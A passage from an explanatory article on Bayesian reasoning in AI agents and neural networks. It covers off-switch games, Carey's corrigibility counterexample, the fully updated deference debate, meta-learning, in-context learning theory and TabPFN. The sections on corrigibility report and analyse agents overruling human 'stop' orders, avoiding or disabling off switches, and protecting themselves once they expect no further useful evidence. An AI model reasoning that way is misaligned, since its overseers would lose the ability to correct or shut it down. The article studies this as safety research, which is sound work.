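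A designer can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful to the human when its uncertainty matched the true posterior. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but reduced its value, which fell faster when the robot had more actions to choose from. Interrupting someone also reduces the robot's value. If each interruption reduces it by k, the robot tolerates an error rate of only 1 − p − k.

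The derivation also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

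| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, her best reply is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. If it runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, the average rises to 1.75. She therefore does better when the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though she is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the optimal assistant defer less often.

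### A wrong model of her choices

The tolerated error rate depends on p, and p comes from a likelihood function that someone chose. Suppose an agent has watched a traveller take six cheap trains and four fast ones. She holds a ticket for a fast train, and the agent is about to exchange it for a cheap one. The exchange is worth +1 if she values price and −1 if she values speed. If she stops the agent, she keeps her ticket, which is worth 0.

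Her true β is 0.5, so if she values price she takes the cheap train about 62 times in 100. With even prior odds, the posterior for "price" is 1/(1 + exp(−β × tally)), where the tally is her cheap choices minus her fast ones, here 2. An agent that uses the correct β gets a posterior of 0.73. An agent that assumes β is 2 treats each choice as much stronger evidence and gets 0.98. The error rate that the agent tolerates falls from 27 per cent to 2 per cent.

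Suppose that she thinks harder about the exchange than about her daily choice of train, and errs one time in ten. (If she erred as often as in her train choices, 38 times in 100, neither agent would defer.)

| | Correct β (0.5) | Wrong β (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior for "price" | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Calculated value of going ahead | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Calculated value of waiting | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Decision | wait | go ahead |
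| Posterior for "price" if she says "stop" | 0.23 | 0.86 |

By the correct calculation, going ahead leaves her worse off by 0.17 on average. The second agent is explicitly Bayesian, is uncertain about the reward, and includes the true reward among its hypotheses. Its only error is the 2 in its likelihood, which is enough to make it treat her "stop" as a mistake.

One remedy is to treat β as unknown too. The record of six and four is about 17 times as probable at β = 0.5 as at β = 2. An agent that starts with even odds on the two values therefore ends with a posterior of about 0.75 for "price" and tolerates an error rate of about 25 per cent. This works only if the candidate values of β include one close to the true value and her errors are random in the way the Boltzmann choice model assumes.

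### Obedience and its price

Disobeying an order can sometimes be better for the person who gave it. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives a long series of orders and can either follow each one or act on its own estimate of the reward. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human makes mistakes, a robot that learns from her orders can serve her better than one that simply follows them, and in the long run it obeys only when the order is right.

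That argument assumes the robot's model is correct, but Milli and colleagues also tested incorrect models. In their simulations, the robot chose among ten actions and estimated how much the human cared about each of several features. Robots that considered irrelevant features obeyed more than they should have but still did better than a robot that followed every order. Robots that lacked a relevant feature obeyed too little and could do worse than the fully obedient robot. For example, if a travel agent models only price and speed, and a customer orders a slower, more expensive train because its station has step-free access, her order looks like a mistake under every hypothesis the agent can consider.

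They also find that a robot acting on the single most likely reward function takes the same actions whatever β it assumes, because a wrong β only rescales the estimate. In the ticket example, "price" is the more likely hypothesis at either β. With the full Bayesian calculation, a wrong β can change the robot's actions. But a single estimate gives no probability from which to work out a tolerated error rate.

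Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period. For the first ten orders, say, the robot obeys and counts how often its estimate from a first order would have led it to choose what the human asked for. With an adequate set of features, the most-likely-reward robot should agree with the human almost every time. If it doesn't, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. They conclude that designers should aim for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but should meanwhile make sure the robots err on the side of obedience.

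### Treating a written reward as evidence

Most designers write a reward function down instead of leaving the agent to infer it. An agent that takes the written function literally has no uncertainty about its goal and so no reason to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written function as one more observation. They assume that a designer tends to write a reward function that produces good behaviour in the environment where she plans to test it. The posterior is

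p(true reward | written reward) ∝ p(true reward) × exp(β × V) / Z,

where V is the value, under the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. Z adds up the same exponential over everything that the designer could have written, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards.

The test is a grid called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on a map of 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and forgets that lava exists. The robot then has to cross a map that is 5 per cent lava. Every penalty for lava leads to the same behaviour on the first map, so V and Z don't depend on the penalty. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from the written reward, and its posterior for the lava penalty is as wide as the prior.

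The robot still has to use this uncertainty when it plans. Planning for the average reward would ignore it, for the reason given by Ramachandran and Amir's theorem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample reward functions from the posterior and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the samples. This is an extreme version of the cautious rule under which the agent books the mid-priced train. The resulting robot crossed lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava sensor and had only 50 raw measurements of each cell. Both robots did worse when the designer wrote her reward in terms of a classifier's labels. The literal robot went wrong when the classifier labelled lava as the target, and the cautious robot's inference became harder because it had to use the classifier's labels instead of the raw measurements.

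The paper concedes that the same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. As a next step, it proposes asking the designer about whatever the posterior leaves uncertain, which would bring a person back into the decision.

### Faults in the agent's own code

Inverse reward design treats the written reward as data, but the prior and the likelihood remain in the program. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens if that code contains a mistake. In his example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human and a safe one is worth 1. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth 2 or −50. In one game out of ten, a programmer's sign error changes the robot's formula to 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice.

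The error does harm in the 5 per cent of games where θ is also 1, and the human loses 50 in each of these. Even if everything else goes perfectly, her average payoff is −1.05. An off switch that the robot can choose to ignore makes no difference. If the programmers instead hard-code obedience to the switch, she can order the safe action, press the switch whenever the robot disobeys, and average 0.9. But if a faulty robot can avoid the places where the switch works, it will. Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown causes other problems. A large reward makes a healthy robot switch itself off, and if the reward exactly compensates for shutdown, trivial advantages and disadvantages determine the outcome.

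Carey chose numbers that make rare faults very harmful, so his example shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it would happen. The example also doesn't contradict the off-switch theorem, which assumes a correct posterior. Carey objects that people most need an off switch when such assumptions have failed, and he notes that a wrong prior would do the same damage as the sign error. A trial period might not reveal the fault. If a robot's code can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, the robot will appear to predict the human's orders perfectly and then carry out the bad action. Carey wants a small, separately verified module that can shut the agent down whatever is wrong elsewhere, and an agent that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a system could be built within the cooperative framework.

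Some later proposals are similar. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds acceptance of shutdown from a small set of separate utilities, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines uncertainty with a shutdown command whose value doesn't depend on the task. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that technical solutions of this general kind reduce performance considerably. He also argues that the loss may not be justified, because there is little evidence so far that agents would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe.

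### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises a different objection, the problem of fully updated deference. The off-switch game gives the robot only one source of information, the human's decision about the switch. Yudkowsky's objection can be shown by adding a fourth move, in which the robot disables the switch, learns what she wants at a loss of c, and then acts only if the action is good. With perfect information, this move is worth p − c, while waiting is worth p − e. The robot therefore defers only if c is greater than e, the loss from her errors. If c is smaller, the value of information, which was the reason to defer, becomes a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation at the end of the off-switch paper.

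If the robot's hypotheses include the truth, the fourth move is good for the human too, because she also receives p − c. The danger arises when the hypotheses leave out the truth. Scott Alexander illustrates this in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and which is uncertain only about the colour. Once people tell it "red", they have no other information it needs, and their attempts to switch it off are just an obstacle. The ticket agent would fail the same way if the traveller wanted to cancel her trip. It would ask whether she preferred price or speed, become nearly certain of the answer, and from then on tolerate almost no error in her decision to stop it.

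Russell's main reply, which Alexander quotes, is that an agent should never become certain of something false. That could happen only if the designer gave the true reward function a prior probability of zero, as in the paperclip story. An agent with a broad prior would remain uncertain, act cautiously and ask permission, even to "do nothing and keep observing" unless that was guaranteed to be harmless. Yudkowsky answers that the agent stops deferring when it expects no further evidence worth collecting, even if it isn't certain, and that if it can foresee reaching that point, it has a reason to protect itself now.

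Russell also defends the idea of learning values at all. Someone who can't work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in her head makes real progress by writing down an algorithm that can. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves. But if the rule is wrong, he argues, the agent will carry out whatever it has learned and won't let anyone edit the rule. (Russell accepts that nobody yet knows how to make systems trained by deep learning play such games, but denies that this is true of AI in general.)

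Alexander doesn't take a side, but he says the crux is whether the agent could end up with a model of what people want that is wrong and can't be corrected. Russell's condition on the prior is necessary but not enough to rule this out. The ticket agent with the wrong β had the truth among its hypotheses and still overruled the traveller. If the traveller bought cheap tickets only because the website listed them first, more data would make the agent more confident without making it more correct. More data also can't distinguish a sensible traveller from Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse one. Yudkowsky makes the stronger prediction that any learning rule people can now write down would end far from human values, but he has not proved it. His argument also has less force while an agent has a lot left to learn and the people who might stop it are its easiest source of evidence.

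Russell adds that a small error in the prior might not matter. If the prior excludes the true reward function but includes one that is "0.1% different", people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible value, which is probably far more than they could achieve unaided. But he defines the difference by the outcome after the agent has optimised, which a designer can't observe in advance. In Lavaland, for example, the reward function with no lava penalty matched the true one perfectly on the training map.

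## Why would a network trained only to predict behave like a Bayesian?

Designers wrote the prior and the likelihood for every agent in the last two sections. The network in the first section, which learned from 1,000 simulated travellers, was given neither, but it still made the Bayesian forecast of 0.790 after one cheap choice. It did so because training minimises the log loss, which is lowest on average when the network's forecasts equal the posterior predictive.

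### The best forecast under log loss

The log loss of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A network that gives a probability of 0.790 to the traveller taking the cheap train has a log loss of 0.236 if she takes it and 1.561 if she doesn't.

Of the simulated travellers who take the cheap train first, 79 per cent take it again. A forecast of 0.790 for this group has an average loss of 0.514, compared with 0.547 for a forecast of 0.881, which would be right if they all valued price. The network therefore gets a lower loss by averaging over the two types than by assuming that every traveller is the likelier type.

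Ortega and colleagues give the general argument. Let P(θ) be the share of training sequences that come from latent task θ, P(x | θ) the probability of a sequence x under that task, and q(x) the probability that the network gives it. The expected loss is

Σ over θ of P(θ) × Σ over x of P(x | θ) × (−log q(x)).

The network never sees θ, so q(x) is the same for every task, and one can add up the tasks first. This leaves only the mixture P(x), the sum of P(θ) P(x | θ) over all tasks. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

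−Σ P(x) log q(x) = −Σ P(x) log P(x) + Σ P(x) log (P(x) / q(x)).

The first part is the entropy of the data, which no predictor can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if q equals P and positive otherwise. For the travellers above, the entropy is 0.514, and a forecast of 0.881 adds a divergence of 0.033. The best predictor is therefore P itself. When it predicts one step at a time, Bayes' rule gives

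P(next | past) = Σ over θ of P(θ | past) × P(next | θ, past),

which is the posterior predictive. The prior is the share of each task in the training data.

Ortega and colleagues describe the training data as already filtered by Bayes' rule. Of the 500 simulated travellers who take the cheap train first, 440 value price, and this proportion, 0.88, equals the posterior to two decimal places. It results from how the simulator generates travellers, without anyone computing it, and the network only has to match what they do next.

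The Bayesian mixture also loses little by not knowing the task. Over a whole sequence, its total log loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knew the true task θ by at most log(1/P(θ)). For the two types of traveller this bound is 0.693, however many trips they make. The mixture's forecasts converge on those of the true task, even if the posterior never concentrates on that task because another one makes the same predictions.

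### What the result assumes

The derivation identifies the best possible predictor, but a real network comes close to it only if three conditions hold. There must be enough training sequences for their average loss to approximate the expected loss. The network must be able to represent the posterior predictive, with enough memory for everything relevant in the past. Training must also find the minimum or something near it, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption".

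Finally, the test sequences must come from the training mixture. The expected loss weights each error by how often the history before it occurs. Ten cheap trips followed by ten fast ones occur about once in six billion sequences, so a network could make an absurd forecast after them while barely raising its expected loss. This fits Hülskamp and colleagues' finding that separately trained networks disagree on rare datasets. If a task is missing from the mixture, the derivation doesn't determine what the network will do.

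The derivation is also only about outputs. The memorised table from the first section reaches the same minimum loss as a network that keeps a tally, so a low loss shows only that a system is as-if Bayesian on the sequences it was tested on.

### Networks with a memory

Meta-learning means training a system on many related tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. Ortega and colleagues review a version that uses recurrent networks. At each step, such a network takes in the latest observation and the contents of its memory, then outputs a forecast and an updated memory. Training repeats four steps:

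1. Reset the memory and draw a task from the prior.
2. Generate a sequence from that task, while the network forecasts each observation before receiving it.
3. Add up the log losses over a batch of such sequences.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the total.

After training, the weights stay fixed and only the memory changes, so this is amortised inference, as in prior-data fitted networks. Training can take a great deal of compute, and for a problem as small as the two trains, the explicit program needs far less.

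Ortega and colleagues consider a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, the Bayesian probability that the next toss is heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so a forecaster needs to remember only how many heads and tails have come up. Heads then tails gives the same counts as tails then heads, and the two sequences are equally likely. Sequences whose probability does not depend on the order of their items are called exchangeable. Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory in two dimensions. The points formed a grid much like the grid of possible counts.

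Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using 14 tasks for which they could compute the best behaviour exactly. In ten tasks the agent had to predict coin flips, rolls of three-sided dice, or numbers drawn from standard distributions. The other four were bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs and has to balance learning about the levers against collecting rewards. The researchers trained the bandit agents on reward instead of log loss. All the agents were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a type of recurrent network.

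After training on sequences of 20 steps, the agents made forecasts and earned rewards "virtually indistinguishable" from those of Bayes-optimal agents. Ten networks with different starting weights behaved differently early in training but converged on the same solution. Networks without a memory, which received only the last few observations, did much worse when that window was short, as expected when the capacity condition fails.

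Mikulik and colleagues then compared the agents' internal states with those of the Bayesian agent. They trained a small network to translate an agent's memory into the Bayesian agent's state, such as its counts of heads and tails, then put the translated state into the Bayesian program and checked whether it gave the same outputs. This worked well, but translating the Bayesian state into the agent's memory was less reliable, probably because the agent stores more than it needs. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, but the training objective doesn't reward the agent for discarding the difference, so the two sequences may leave its memory in different states. The counts alone would then not determine which state to produce.

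One of their control experiments weakens the structural evidence. In the bandit tasks, the memory of an *untrained* network also translated into the Bayesian state with little error. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network's memory holds a distinct trace of almost every history, from which a translator can compute the counts. Reading counts from a network's memory therefore doesn't show that training put them there.

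Agents that learn this way from reward also acquire a fixed attitude to risk. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that they consider only the average return and act in unfamiliar situations as if they knew the probabilities. The explicit agent that booked train tickets could base its decision on the worst tenth of outcomes instead of the average without changing its posterior. A meta-trained agent has no separate decision rule to replace, so the researchers changed the training procedure, which made the agents sensitive to risk and to gaps in their own knowledge.

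The researchers chose the tasks in these experiments, but Ortega and colleagues argue that meta-learning can also happen unintentionally. If a network with limited memory trains on one endless stream of data, some memory state must keep recurring, and the stretches of data between its occurrences act like separate tasks. The designers then can't easily control what the network learns to infer.

### From documents to prompts

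A language model's training text isn't divided into tasks either, and a prompt made of examples looks unlike most of that text, so the log-loss result doesn't directly cover such prompts. Xie and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor of the training documents can still identify the task in the prompt.

In their model, the writer of each document first draws a concept θ from a prior. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a chain of unobserved states in which each state depends only on the one before and produces a token. In a biography, the state might go from "name" to "nationality" to "occupation". A prompt has n examples of k tokens each, separated by a delimiter such as a line break, and the last token of each example is the answer. All the examples share one concept, θ*, but each starts afresh, so "German" is followed by "Mahatma Gandhi" in the prompt,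 whereas a biography would continue with an occupation.

The tokens within an example are good evidence about the concept, while the jumps between examples can be misleading. To see which wins, compare θ* with a rival concept θ. After n examples,

p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*) = exp(n × r),

where r is the average log-ratio per example. If r settles at a negative number, the rival's posterior weight shrinks exponentially. Xie and colleagues' *distinguishability condition* ensures this for every rival:

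KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε_start + ε_delim.

Each KL term measures how strongly, on average, one token of an example favours θ* over the rival. The right-hand side bounds how misleading the jumps can be. Its first term is larger if some hidden states rarely begin a document, and its second is larger if line breaks are much more common under some concepts than under others.

Suppose each token favours θ* by 0.5 and the two error terms add up to 2. An example of five tokens provides 2.5, which satisfies the condition, and ten such examples reduce the rival's weight relative to θ* by a factor of about 150 or more. An example of three tokens provides only 1.5, so the condition fails and adding more examples may not help.

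If the condition holds, the predictor's top answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows. The theorem covers only the top answer, so the predictor's probabilities could still be wrong. Two further theorems cover concepts too similar to θ* to rule out. These concepts also give similar answers, and the extra error they cause falls roughly in proportion to 1/k.

These theorems describe the distribution of documents, and Xie and colleagues assume that the language model reproduces it exactly. They also assume that θ* is one of the training concepts and that, under θ*, any hidden state can follow any other. Much of the argument depends on the exact fit. Prompts are very improbable as documents, so a network could achieve an almost perfect training loss and still make different predictions on them than the ideal predictor would.

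Experiments by Xie and colleagues show that this can happen. They generated an artificial dataset called GINC from a mixture of five equally likely concepts, with 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. Each hidden state pairs one of ten entities with one of ten properties, and a lookup table gives the token for each pair. The concept determines how one property follows another, while the entity changes slowly. They trained transformers and an LSTM on these documents, then tested them on prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples, as the theory predicts. The table gives the results for 64 examples of ten tokens each.

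| Network | Loss on new documents (50-token vocabulary) | Accuracy, 50 tokens | Accuracy, 100 tokens | Accuracy, 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

A larger vocabulary makes the problem easier because each token reveals more about the hidden state. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the LSTM predicted new documents slightly worse than the two larger transformers but was far more accurate on prompts. The difference between the 12-layer and 16-layer transformers is within the margin of error. So a network's loss on documents doesn't determine how well it learns from a prompt. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may do well because they resemble hidden Markov models.

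They also changed the training data to see what in-context learning depends on. When a four-layer transformer was trained on documents from a single concept, extra examples in the prompt didn't improve its accuracy. In-context learning also failed when the training documents were random sequences containing every possible transition. So the network had to train on a mixture of concepts to learn to infer one from a prompt. Even a network trained on a mixture failed on new concepts from outside it, a case the theorem excludes.

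Some results resemble the quirks of large language models. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. A Bayesian predictor could also be sensitive to order here, because the order of tokens matters in a hidden Markov model. In another setting, the network was less accurate with a few examples than with none, and it recovered only as more were added. Xie and colleagues think the prompt's unnatural format interfered with its predictions at first.

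In a small test, GPT-3 completed short passages after seeing five examples. Longer examples raised its accuracy from 69.8 to 70.7 per cent, whereas repeating the short examples to make the prompt longer didn't help. The gain from longer examples agrees with the theory, but it is small.

### Writing the prior as a simulator

Müller and colleagues use the log-loss result to let a researcher choose the prior by choosing a simulator. They train prior-data fitted networks on artificial datasets from that simulator. By the derivation above, the best prediction such a network can make is the posterior predictive distribution under the simulator's prior.

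The prior can be any distribution that a program can sample from, including one over randomly generated neural networks or computer code. This is a practical advantage over methods such as PolicyWalk, which must evaluate the prior and likelihood for every candidate. Müller and colleagues report that their trained networks approximated the predictions of two standard Bayesian models orders of magnitude faster than sampling or variational inference did.

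The best-known network of this kind is TabPFN, which predicts one column of a table from the others. Its developer, Prior Labs, reports in *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) that this version can handle up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns, and that on a standard set of classification problems it beat every other model that predicts in a single pass. Further training on real data improved the results, but after that training the simulator no longer describes the network's whole prior.

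Prior Labs released TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5 in 2026. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applies both versions to explosives and similar compounds. TabPFN made its predictions in much less time than it took to tune and fit XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees.

Its accuracy advantage is less consistent. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with XGBoost on eight medical datasets. TabPFN-3 scored higher on four, including one on diabetes (0.842 against 0.828), but all four leads were within the margin of error. XGBoost led clearly on two sets of intensive-care records (0.819 against 0.792, and 0.792 against 0.759).

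Scores like these don't measure how Bayesian the network is. Nobody knows the true posterior for a hospital's records, so when TabPFN scores badly, we can't tell whether its simulated tables are unlike real ones or the network computes the posterior predictive badly. It could also score well despite approximating the posterior predictive poorly, if its prior is well chosen.

### How far a trained network is from the Bayesian forecast

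When the true posterior is known, researchers can measure the network's own contribution to the error. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, do this for squared error, where the best prediction is the posterior mean. The average error splits into two parts:

average error = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

The *Bayes gap* is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the posterior mean. The *posterior variance* is the uncertainty a perfect Bayesian would still have after seeing the same examples.

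Suppose that a network has to estimate how likely a traveller is to take the cheap train, after seeing her take it once. The true value is 0.881 or 0.119, and the posterior mean is 0.790. If the network outputs 0.750, its Bayes gap is 0.0016, while the posterior variance is 0.061. Better training could remove only the 0.0016. More evidence about her reduces the variance, which would be 0.0014 after three cheap choices. (The reduction holds on average. A fast choice after the cheap one would raise the variance to 0.145.)

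This identity holds for any predictor, however badly trained, so it doesn't by itself show that in-context learning is Bayesian. That depends on whether the Bayes gap is small. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the expected gap is at most of the order of

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here m is the number of features that the network learns, N is the number of training prompts, p is the number of examples in each, and d is the number of dimensions of an example. The exponent α, which is at most 1, describes how smoothly the Bayesian prediction changes with the examples. More features let the network approximate that prediction more closely, but they also need more data. Longer prompts reduce the second term but not the third, because they give more information about each task without adding new tasks.

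The bound applies to a simplified transformer that averages all examples equally. Equal averaging is enough when the examples are exchangeable, but practical language models use attention that weights tokens unequally. The proof also assumes that training finds the parameters with the lowest loss.

The result for the posterior variance doesn't depend on the architecture, because it describes the Bayesian predictor itself. If the training tasks belong to several families, such as linear and non-linear functions, uncertainty about the family falls exponentially with the number of examples, provided each new example counts, on average, as evidence against every wrong family. The remaining error is no larger than the best guarantee available to a method that knows the family.

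Wakayama and Suzuki tested the predictions on a standard GPT-2 architecture, using artificial tasks from two families. A formula that combined N and p explained 91 per cent of the variation in the Bayes gap, while a formula using N alone explained 3 per cent and one using p alone explained 2 per cent. The well-trained network stayed close to the exact Bayesian predictor, and after a few examples both approached a predictor that was given the task's family. Wakayama and Suzuki take these results as support for the general trend, but not for the exact constants or exponents in their bound.

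Two other comparisons of transformers with exact Bayesian answers give similar results. *Universal priors* (2026) considers a problem in which the prior itself has to be inferred. With only 2, 5 or 10 candidate priors, the researchers could compute the exact Bayesian estimate, and a trained transformer came very close to it. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) also finds that a transformer can approximate the Bayesian predictor, but less well as the mixture of tasks gains dimensions or components.

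Some researchers instead describe in-context learning as regression, which can produce the same outputs as Bayesian inference. If a task is linear and both its coefficients and the noise follow bell curves centred on zero, the posterior mean equals the estimate from ridge regression, a standard method that favours small coefficients. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove that, for models with fixed features, linear outputs and squared error, explicitly adjusting a model's parameters to the context and letting a network adapt implicitly both amount to a form of ridge regression. A close match between a network's outputs and the posterior mean therefore can't show which description fits the network's internal computation.

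Wakayama and Suzuki also show that when test inputs differ from those in training, the Bayes gap can grow by at most a constant times the distance between the training and test prompts. The constant depends on how sharply the network and the Bayesian predictor respond to small changes in the prompt. The guarantee assumes that the tasks still come from the training mixture.

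## Which prior does a trained network act on when the task is new?

For a task outside the training mixture, the log-loss derivation doesn't determine the network's forecast, and the Bayesian forecast depends on the prior. A network whose prior contains only its training tasks will treat a new task as one of the old ones, while a network with a broader prior can learn the new task from the prompt. Several groups have tested small transformers on tasks drawn at random from a known distribution, so they could calculate the Bayesian forecast under either prior.

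### Memorising and generalising predictors

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used linear regression. A task is a list of eight numbers, w. Each example consists of eight random inputs, x, and an output

y = w · x + noise,

where the noise has variance 0.25. A prompt contains up to 16 examples of one task, and the network predicts each output from the examples before it. The researchers drew M tasks from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension. They trained a transformer on fresh examples of those M tasks only, then tested it on the same tasks and on new ones from the same bell curve.

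They compared the network with two Bayesian estimators. The *memorising predictor* has a prior that gives each of the M training tasks equal probability and every other task zero. Its estimate of w is the average of the training tasks, each weighted by

exp(−(sum of its squared errors on the prompt) / (2 × noise variance)).

The *generalising predictor* has the whole bell curve as its prior. Its estimate is ridge regression,

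(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X and y hold the inputs and outputs in the prompt, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. (The names of the two predictors come from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025).) Both predictors learn from the prompt. The memorising predictor uses it to work out which training task it is looking at.

In one dimension, a task is a slope. Suppose the training tasks had slopes −1 and 2, and the prompt contains one example, x = 1 and y = 1. The slope −1 gives an error of 2 and gets a weight of exp(−4/0.5), or e⁻⁸. The slope 2 gives an error of 1 and gets a weight of e⁻². Dividing each weight by their total gives 0.002 and 0.998, so the memorising predictor estimates a slope of 1.99. Ridge regression estimates 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.80.

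| Prompt | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 1, once | 1.99 | 0.80 |
| x = 1, y = 1, ten times | 2.00 | 0.98 |
| x = 1, y = 2, once | 2.00 | 1.60 |

If the true slope is 1, more examples make the memorising predictor more certain of the wrong answer, while the generalising predictor approaches the right one. If the true slope is 2, which was in the training data, the memorising predictor is almost exactly right after one example, while the generalising predictor is still well short of the right answer.

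### The task-diversity threshold

With up to about 64 training tasks, Raventós and colleagues' transformer closely matched the memorising predictor. It did as well as possible on the tasks it had seen and much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With more tasks, its errors moved towards those of ridge regression. The memorising predictor also approaches ridge regression as the training tasks cover more of the task space, but the transformer did so with far fewer tasks.

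The researchers then gave the network more examples of each task while keeping the number of tasks fixed. More data should push it towards the memorising predictor, which has the lowest possible training loss. Between 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁴ tasks, it did, and the network's predictions became less like ridge regression. Above a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), extra data made them more like ridge regression. The memorising predictor still did significantly worse than ridge regression on new tasks at that point, so there were still too few tasks for the two priors to give the same answers.

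A possible explanation is that the network had not trained long enough. Raventós and colleagues checked this on a smaller network, whose threshold lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Training it four times as long, for two million steps, did not move the threshold. Below the threshold, the network's distance from ridge regression fell and then rose. The number of training steps before it began to rise grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so quadrupling the tasks about doubled the steps. Above 2¹⁰ tasks this pattern did not hold, and the distance was still falling when training ended.

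The network might also have been unable to store so many tasks precisely. To model this, the researchers blurred the memorising prior by replacing each training task with a small bell curve centred on it, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still beat the estimator that used this blurred prior, so simple blurring doesn't fully explain its performance.

The threshold depends on the network and the problem. It was about 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions, 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32, which is slow growth given that the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with dimension. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. Adding layers to the small network raised the threshold.

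### Non-Bayesian with respect to what?

Raventós and colleagues call the result "non-Bayesian" in their title because the network departs from the memorising predictor, which is the best predictor for the training distribution. Above the threshold, the network's training loss is higher than this predictor's would be, so the condition that training finds the minimum doesn't hold. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference on the training distribution can't fully explain in-context learning.

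But ridge regression is also Bayesian, under the bell-curve prior, so the same network is as-if Bayesian with respect to the distribution from which the researchers drew its tasks. When they instead drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, a network above the threshold learned the best estimator for that distribution, so ridge regression isn't just a default.

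These experiments compare predictions, and different posteriors can give the same average prediction. Aswadi and colleagues therefore estimate the prior itself from sequences that the network generates. If a network trained on the two types of traveller starts from an empty prompt and generates many long records of choices, the share of cheap trains should be close to 0.881 in about half the records and close to 0.119 in the rest. Those shares are samples from its prior over travellers. If the network starts from a record of real choices instead, the shares are samples from its posterior.

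They first tried the method on a transformer trained on sequences of ones and zeros, with every frequency of ones equally likely. After a prompt of 5 ones and 27 zeros, the samples closely followed the exact posterior, which has a mean of 0.18. They then applied it to networks trained on varying numbers of tasks, including regression tasks. The shift from the memorising prior to the generalising one still appeared, so it isn't an artefact of comparing average predictions.

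### Generalisation that later disappears

At intermediate task diversity, a network may at first behave like the generalising predictor and then, with more training, like the memorising one. Researchers call this *transient generalisation*. It is a form of overfitting to tasks that can happen even when no training sequence is repeated. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces the dependence on diversity in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. With 10 training tasks, the loss on new tasks rises during training while the training loss keeps falling, but with 100 tasks, both fall throughout.

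Wurgaft and colleagues try to predict when a network will switch from one predictor to the other. They trained transformers in three settings and wrote down both predictors exactly for each setting.

| Setting | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|
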